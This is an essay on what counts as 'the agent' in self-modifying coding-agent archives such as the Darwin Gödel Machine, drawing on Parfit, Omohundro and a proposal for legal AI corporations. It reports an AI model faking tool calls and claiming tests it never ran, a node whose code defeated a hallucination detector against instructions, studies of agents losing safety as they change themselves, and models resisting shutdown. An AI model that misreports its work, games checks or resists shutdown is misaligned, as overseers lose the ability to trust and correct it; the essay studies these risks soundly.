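The outer loop's score is the weakest candidate for the agent's values. Breeders select racehorses for speed, but it doesn't follow that any horse wants to win. If researchers switched the DGM to another benchmark, the loop would reward something different, but no node's code or model would have changed, so it would be odd to say that every agent in the archive had new values. A node might come to act as if it valued a high score, but to find out we would have to see what it does when the highest-scoring solution isn't the best one.

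### What the claim says in the example

Suppose R's prompt contains a rule to report only tests it has run. Every edit in the example copies this rule into the child except the one that makes C, which deletes the rule to shorten the prompt.

| View | What "the agent kept the rule" says | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Every node has the rule | False, because C lacks it |
| Line of descent | One line kept the rule through all its edits | True of six lines, false of the line to C |
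| Whole tree | Some node has the rule, or every node does | True of some, false of all |
| Best variant | The current winner has the rule | False since C took the title |

On the node view, the claim is about inheritance. Nothing changes B's code, so B can't lose the rule; it can only fail to pass it on. C didn't lose the rule either, since it never had it. Similarly, a religious couple can have an atheist grandchild without anyone in the family having lost their faith.

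On the line view, the agent that ends at C had the rule and lost it at its last edit. This is probably what people mean when they worry about an agent's values drifting. A later edit could restore the rule, so a line that has it at the end may not have kept it throughout.

On the tree view, the claim is very easy to satisfy if it means that some node has the rule, because R has it and stays in the archive unless someone deletes it. If the claim means that every node has the rule, it is very hard to satisfy, because a single bad edit anywhere makes it false.

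### The chance that a value survives

Suppose that each edit independently preserves the rule with probability 0.98, and that no edit ever restores it. The chance that it survives n edits is:

`0.98^n`

The chance that every edit preserves the rule is about 82% for a line of ten edits and about 45% for a tree of forty. Two researchers studying the same process could report these different figures if one measured a line and the other measured the whole tree.

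On average, fewer than one of the forty edits drops the rule, so the 45% doesn't mean that most nodes are likely to lack it. The number of nodes affected depends on where the loss occurs. If the edit that made B had dropped the rule, B, C, D and E would all lack it, whereas a loss at F would affect only F.

The 0.98 figure would also be hard to establish. Even if researchers checked all forty edits and found no loss, the true loss rate could be as high as 7.2% per edit, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a line of ten edits would keep the rule only about 47% of the time. To rule out a loss rate above 2%, researchers would need to check about 150 edits and find no loss.

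The edits are not really independent, because the same model writes all of them and may drop the rule often or never. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model never drops the rule and a 50% chance that it drops the rule in 4% of edits. The average rate is still 2%, but the chance that the whole tree keeps the rule rises from 45% to 60%.

Selection can have the opposite effect. If the outer loop favours high scores and dropping the rule raises the score, nodes without the rule will have more children. In the example, C is the only node without the rule and is the most likely next parent, with a 40% chance.

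The effect on the best variant can be even larger. Suppose that any node without the rule outscores every node that has it. The winner then has the rule only if none of the forty edits dropped it. The chance of that is 45%, compared with the 82% we would expect from the winner's own line if it were ten edits long. With eighty edits, the chance would be 20%. A longer search finds better code, but on this assumption it is also more likely to select a variant that has lost the rule.

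Selection can protect a value too. An agent that claims to have run tests when it hasn't will probably miss some bugs and score lower. Values that lower an agent's score are most at risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the DGM's loop could amplify misalignment over generations.

### Nodes 96 and 114

The DGM's side experiment on faked tool use is a small example of selection favouring the wrong node. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text, without calling the tool, when its context became very long. In one case it described six passing tests that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix this.

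Each node attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned up to one point for showing no sign of faked tool use, and could earn a second only if it passed that check and used tools in every call to the model. The node's score was its average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. While the agents edited themselves, the researchers hid the checking code from them, because agents exploited the measure more often when they could see the code.

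Node 96 scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem. Earlier edits in its lineage had improved the records of tool use, and later ones tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when no call was made. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits but did not solve the problem. Its code defeated the detection method, although the researchers had given an instruction against this.

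Both nodes had the same frozen model and scoring rule, so they differed in their scaffolds. The root already faked tool use, so it is not quite right to say that node 114 lost its honesty. The experiment tested whether an agent could gain a value that the root lacked, and whether it would respect an instruction along the way.

On the node view, node 114's parent disregarded the instruction when it wrote node 114. Node 114 got the perfect score of 2.0, but with code it had not written. One agent broke the rule and a different one benefited, so it is hard to say that either got the score by cheating.

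On the line view, the line to node 114 is a single agent that broke the instruction at an earlier stage and benefited at its last stage. The line to node 96 did neither and made real progress on the problem. On the tree view, one agent partly solved the problem and also cheated, so a report that mentioned only one of these would be misleading.

The best-variant view gives the most worrying result. Node 114 has the highest score, so it counts as "the agent" even though it did not solve the problem. Node 96 is not among its ancestors, because node 96 took more edits to reach than node 114's only intermediate ancestor. If the nodes are numbered in the order they appeared, "the agent" was first node 96, a genuine partial solution, and then node 114, a false perfect solution on another branch. Zhang and colleagues discovered that the solution was false by reading the code. A procedure that released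 the highest-scoring node without this check would have released node 114.

We can't estimate how often this happens from one case with only three tasks per node, but the case shows that selection can favour a failure of values. The 82% and 45% above could therefore both be too optimistic for the variant people end up using.

### Studies of safety loss

Since 2025, several groups have measured whether agents become less safe as they change themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents changed their own models, memories, tools or workflows. Zhao and colleagues studied agents with growing memories, and Das and colleagues studied personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The table gives some of their results for agents with frozen models.

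| Study | What changed | What the figures measure | Original agent (%) | Changed agent (%) | What the researchers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | The end of one line |
| Shao and colleagues | Workflow for coding | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | The best variant from a search |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory of web tasks | Harmful requests carried out, average of five models | 41.2 | 53.4 | One line for each model |
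| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Safety tests failed | 24.3 | 32.2 | Many lines, none of which branched |

All four results agree, but most of them concern single lines. The workflow experiment comes closer to an archive, because it searched a tree of possible workflows for 20 iterations. Shao and colleagues then tested the safety of only the starting workflow and the one that did best at coding. The latter generated three answers and sometimes chose a harmful one because it was more detailed. We can't tell whether the other workflows in the search had also become less safe.

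Das and colleagues also report that the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their unchanged twins failed none. But their procedure searched for tests that the changed agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass, so the zero is partly a result of the search. The table uses all 3,435 attempts made by each kind of agent during that search, which show a smaller difference that is still unlikely to be due to chance.

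An agent can also lose its safety suddenly, which doesn't fit a fixed chance of loss per edit. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn high ratings.

Whether an agent kept its values also depends on which version it is compared with. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring each version's drift from the initial model rather than from the version just before it. Otherwise, many small changes could each pass a check while adding up to a large one. In a tree, comparing every node with the root would provide a common standard, though two nodes equally far from the root might have changed in opposite ways.

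The best evidence about whole archives comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different Zhang and a different group. In the study, language models made programs more efficient, but the programs still had to act only with permission. Forty-eight runs used the DGM's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, along with parts of another system. The programs passed every test for eight iterations, after which the researchers introduced a new way for permission to lapse.

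In 22 of the 48 runs, the program with the best recorded score was now unsafe and stayed on top through iteration 100, even though each of those archives also contained a correct program. When the researchers ranked the same programs by current tests, the top-ranked program was correct in all 48 runs. On a separate set of tests, six of these top-ranked programs were still unsafe, compared with 24 of those chosen by their old scores.

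In those 22 runs, the claim that the agent stayed safe is true if it means that some node in the tree was safe, and false if it means that the best variant was. The unsafe programs also complicate the claim that a node can't lose its values. A node can't lose an instruction without an edit, but it can stop achieving the instruction's purpose. Some of the unsafe programs saved the result of a permission check and reused it later, which was harmless under the old rules. After the rules changed, the same code led them to act without permission.

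Separate models with fixed weights did all the editing of these programs. For coding agents that edit themselves, evidence about whole trees is still missing. Liu and colleagues say they ran no dedicated safety audits of MGM's agents. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the DGM's agents, but they scored the agents on coding. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the released logs cover six runs of the DGM and its reduced versions. Someone could use the released code to rebuild the nodes and give each the same safety test, which would show how often an edit loses a value and whether the loss tends to raise the score.

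### Parfit's young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be canceled only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

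When he does ask her, years later, she may feel that her promise still binds her, because the man she made it to is no longer there to release her. Parfit thinks that talk of earlier and later selves is a natural way to describe a life in which the psychological connections have become weak, but he doesn't think the older man is literally someone else.

The Russian has one future, so if his later self abandons the ideals, nobody is left who holds them. B, as a parent in an archive, has several children and also remains in the archive itself. If C drops the rule about reporting tests, B still has it, and D and E may too. By the Russian's standard, D and E would then continue B, while C would be a corrupted later self.

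By this standard, a descendant stops being the agent as soon as it loses the agent's values, so "the agent kept its values" can never be false. C could not be a counterexample, because it would no longer count as the agent. The claim is informative only if we first identify the agent in some other way, for instance by a line of descent, and then check its values.

An archive also makes the wife's promise less necessary because, unlike the Russian's wife, its users can go back to the younger self. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar in the permission study, where they spent six generations trying to repair 42 programs that had become unsafe. When the editor kept working on the current code, 14 were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when it started each time from the original program. The advantage varied with the model that did the editing.

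### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents will tend to protect their goals. A rational agent judges a change by its current goals. If it changed those goals, its future self would pursue the new ones, and the result would usually be worse by the standard of the old ones. His example is a book-loving agent whose goals an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would have good reason to prevent this, although its later self would be quite happy. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as an agent with so few resources that storing all its goals is a burden.

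The argument assumes that the agent has goals about the future, can predict what a change will do and has some control over whether it happens. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional ones about idealized agents. A DGM node is far from this ideal, because nothing in the design requires it to consider what the child will value or lets it decide which nodes have descendants. So the argument gives little reason to expect a node to protect its values. Zhang and colleagues seem to expect the opposite problem, since they say that if researchers built in safety directives, the challenge would be giving the system an incentive to keep them.

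If B did reason as Omohundro describes, though, it would not need to know whether its children are the same agent as itself. If B wants honest test reports, it has reason to prefer a child that makes them over one that fakes them in either case. Omohundro writes about an agent's future self, but his argument works equally well for successors that are separate agents, so a defender of the node view can accept it.

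On this argument, an agent with one future should avoid any edit that might change its goals unless the benefit is large. B can take more risks because it has many children that differ from one another, and one bad child leaves B and the others as they were. This is safe only if the bad child gains no advantage. If people release only the highest-scoring variant, and dropping the rule raises the score, one bad edit in forty can determine which variant they release.

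B would therefore have reason to care about how the loop selects nodes as well as what its own edits do. It would also have to decide what counts as success. If a shared stage can want only that some or all of its lines continue, as Lewis thought, it may likewise be able to want only that some or all of them keep a value. The wish that some line keeps the value is already satisfied while B is stored. But an agent that wants honest reports in the world, and not just one honest descendant, would gain little from a copy that nobody runs.

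## Whether the question of identity needs an answer

Whether the agent improved itself or kept its values has depended so far on what we count as the agent. Parfit argues in *The Unimportance of Identity* that a question like what counts as the agent can be empty, meaning that someone could know the full truth about what happened without answering it.

One of his examples is an audio system whose owner replaces some of the components, keeps the others and asks whether he still has the same system. The owner already knows which parts are new, so "yes" and "no" would describe the same events in different words. He could still learn only whether it would be correct to call the result the same system.

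Parfit thinks this can also be true of people. Suppose surgeons replace some proportion of a woman's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, she is clearly still there. If they replace all of them, many people would say the result is only a replica. At 30, 50 or 70 per cent, most people don't know what to say. If there were always an answer, some critical set of cells would have to make the difference. Nobody could find it, because in every case whoever woke up would believe she was the original.

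Parfit thinks division is an empty question too, although he calls "neither" the best description of it. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), a reply to Brueckner, he explains that "best" does not mean "true". The concept of a person doesn't settle the case, and if we decide to refine the concept, "neither" is the simplest and least arbitrary choice.

Some answers are still wrong even when a question is empty. No choice of words can make B and C one node, for instance.

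### What the records leave out

Suppose two engineers have complete records of the example archive, including every node's code, parent and score. One says B became C, and the other says B made C. They expect the same results from any further test, and give each node the same odds of being the next parent. It is hard to see what fact one could know that the other could not.

Much remains unknown, including C's true success rate, why the edit helped and how C would handle a task nobody has tried. These are questions about C's code and behaviour, and choosing between "became" and "made" would not help answer them.

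Parfit points out that people usually ask about identity because they lack other facts. A customer who asks whether she is using the same agent as last week probably wants to know whether someone has changed the files. That question isn't empty, and checking the records would answer it.

He also accepts that the answer can depend on facts beyond the case. If something strange happens to an unknown animal, whether it has survived or reproduced may depend on how animals of that kind naturally develop. A DGM node has no natural development to discover. Its designers might have written that every child is a new agent, but this would only show how they chose to use the word "agent".

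Brueckner raised the difficulty that if a range has clear cases at both ends and cases in the middle where the question of identity is empty, it seems to have two sharp boundaries instead of one. Parfit admits that he doesn't know how to solve this. The difficulty is less troubling for a long line of descent, since we can say how much of the root's code remains after each edit without deciding where the root's identity becomes unclear.

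### Johnston's defence of identity

Parfit argues that if identity consists only in other facts, then only those other facts can matter. He reports that Mark Johnston calls this the Argument from Below and answers it with an Argument from Above. In that reply, Johnston argues that the lower-level facts may be trivial in themselves but can still matter because together they make up something important, such as a person's survival.

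Parfit tests the two arguments on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Her being alive consists in her heart and other organs working. Someone who argues from above could say that being alive is good, so it is good that her heart is beating. Parfit thinks this gives too much weight to a word, since "what matters is reality, not how it is described." If the heartbeat does her no good, calling her "alive" can't make it good.

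Johnston also objects that the Argument from Below proves too much, because if everything consists in facts about particles, and those facts don't matter in themselves, then nothing matters. Parfit replies that his argument relies on a closer relation than this. Someone who knew all the facts about continuity and understood the word "person" could work out the facts about identity, but could not work out everything relevant about a person just from knowing how the particles in that person's body moved.

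Johnston agrees that when Adam divides, his relation to each successor contains what matters. But he thinks the case can't show that identity is unimportant, because it is indeterminate whether Adam is identical to either of them. Parfit finds this implausible, because if it would matter greatly that a future person was definitely not Adam, it should also matter if this was indeterminate.

Johnston's idea is most convincing for facts that people create by agreement. A signature is only ink, but it matters when it makes a contract binding. Similarly, if a licence covers "the agent", it can matter whether E counts as the agent, because a company may have broken the law by running E if it doesn't. This gives people a reason to agree on what "the agent" covers, but it doesn't give B a reason to care whether it will be C, the kind of concern Johnston was defending in people.

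### Whether there is a further fact

A more radical reply is that identity is a further fact, beyond continuity. On one version, each person has a soul, so two people could agree about every continuity and still have a real disagreement about where the soul went. Parfit accepts that such a view might have been true but thinks we have no good evidence for it.

The view that identity is a further fact is attractive because of how identity seems from the inside. If someone will be in pain tomorrow, it seems that either I will feel that pain or I won't. This intuition doesn't support such a fact about systems that nobody assumes have experiences. A philosopher could still claim that each node has a hidden identity, but would have to say the same about audio systems, and no test could confirm the claim.

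For such systems, it seems enough to talk about functional identity, a term Menon (2026) uses in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* to mean consistency in behaviour, values and knowledge. He does not claim that the agents he designs are conscious.

If nodes did have experiences, some questions about them would be about more than how we use words. Parfit imagines an unfamiliar creature that wriggles after an injury. Whether it was in pain would be a real question even if we knew everything about its behaviour and nervous system. The same would be true of whether B feels anything now. But that is a different question from whether B continues as C, so evidence of experience would not by itself establish a further fact about identity.

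### Units for the law

People may need an answer even when there is no fact to discover. Parfit suggests that the law might count an audio system as the same one if its new components cost less than half its original price. He calls such rules "mere decisions". Some decisions work better than others, though, and a company that runs an archive of agents has to make them. It can't charge per agent without a way of counting agents, and someone who sues over damage has to name a defendant.

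Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider how the law should identify AI agents. In their opening story, an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models to improve someone's home internet connection. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and it is unclear how many AI actors there were.

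Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each of an AI's actions to a human who can be held responsible. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the right one. They think the law needs both because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. For the same reason, the law can punish an employee who commits a crime as well as an employer who should have prevented it.

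They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, as if they were a single agent. Anna and Betty are two people in either case, so the right unit for deterrence depends on their goals and not on numerical identity.

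If a model treats its copies as substitutes for itself, deleting one copy may do little to deter the others. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that resisted shutdown did so more when their prompt included a warning that the machine held their only copy.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager holds a digital key and can issue limited permissions to other AIs, for instance to spend up to $100. Anything an AI does with the A-corp's credentials legally counts as the A-corp's act, and the credentials record who authorised it. The owners normally risk only what they have invested, but courts can make them pay more in some cases, such as if they have underfunded the A-corp.

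This provides thin identity directly. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through incentives and selection. A manager has reason to share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals, because others could waste the A-corp's money. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close. This prediction concerns an institution that does not yet exist, and it assumes that the AIs respond to gains and losses.

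Copying and gradual change make AI agents hard to identify, but the A-corp avoids both problems. It remains the same legal entity even after its managers replace every AI in it, just as a company can outlast its whole staff. Copies can all act under one A-corp's name, so nobody has to decide which is the original. A copy outside the A-corp gets none of the A-corp's money or permissions unless a manager grants them.

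Thin identity would work for an archive like the DGM's, but thick identity is a poor fit. If a court fined the A-corp, E's stored code would not change, so the fine would not deter E. It could influence the owners, or an outer loop programmed to take costs into account.

### Damage by a child of an approved node

Suppose a company's reviewers approve B to work on customer records. The outer loop later produces E from B, and the company puts E to work under the same product name. E deletes records, which costs customers $100,000.

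If one A-corp with $140,000 owns the whole archive and E acted with its credentials, the customers can sue the A-corp for the full amount without anyone deciding whether E is the same agent as B. But the owners could have set up seven A-corps, one for each node, with $20,000 in each. The customers could then recover only $20,000 from E's A-corp, $80,000 less than from the single A-corp, unless a court made the owners pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage such splitting.

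The credentials would show that E acted for the A-corp, but not that anyone had tested E's code, so they would not settle whether B's approval covered E. One remedy would be to tie permission to work on customer records to the exact code and model that the reviewers tested. E's code would then fail the check. A more lenient rule might extend the approval to any child that kept most of B's code, but a single changed line could have caused the damage. Requiring a new approval for each version would take less work than it sounds, since only nodes that work outside the archive would need one.

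To assign blame, investigators would compare B's code with E's. If B already had the fault, the reviewers may have missed it. If the edit introduced the fault, B's reviewers could not have found it, and the main mistake was putting E to work without a new review. Asking whether E is "really" the approved agent adds nothing to these facts. If the approval said only "the agent", a court might still have to ask that question, so the company should have recorded which version it meant.

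### Choosing a unit for each purpose

The damage case suggests that people don't have to choose one unit for every purpose.

| Purpose | Unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | Node | The result applies to particular code run with a particular model |
| Tracing the cause of a fault | Line of descent | The records show which edit introduced it |
| Judging the method | Whole tree | Failed branches are part of what the method produces and costs |
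| Choosing what to release | Best variant | Users normally get one node |

People already use "the number 12 bus" to mean either a route or a vehicle. A passenger planning a journey needs the route and a mechanic needs the vehicle, and neither has to find out which one is really the number 12 bus.

The purpose also limits the choice of unit. Judging the DGM only by its winning line would leave out its many failed children. If B has a fault, the company should check B's whole clade. In a system like MGM, where an edit can use records from another line, investigators may have to look beyond the line of descent to find the source of a fault.

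"Best variant" is only a title, so the company can use it to choose a candidate but has to review that candidate as a node. If the title passes from C to G, any approval of C still applies only to C.

The main risk of choosing units by purpose is that someone will change units in the middle of an argument. For example:

1. The agent passed the safety review.
2. The agent scores 45%.
3. Therefore, an agent that scores 45% has passed the safety review.

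If the reviewers approved only B, the first premise is true of B and the second is true of C. If agents are nodes, the conclusion is false because no single node makes both premises true. If "the agent" refers throughout to the line that ends at C, the argument is valid and its premises are true, but the conclusion means only that an earlier stage of the line passed the review. That is no reason to release C, just as passing an eye test at twenty is no evidence that a driver can see well at sixty.

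A company could also switch units to its own advantage. It might advertise that its agent has improved for a year, which is true of a line, and then say after an accident that a different agent did the damage, which is true of a node. Customers can check for this by replacing every "the agent" with the name of a particular node, line or tree. If a premise is then false, or the conclusion no longer follows, the company's argument relied on switching units.
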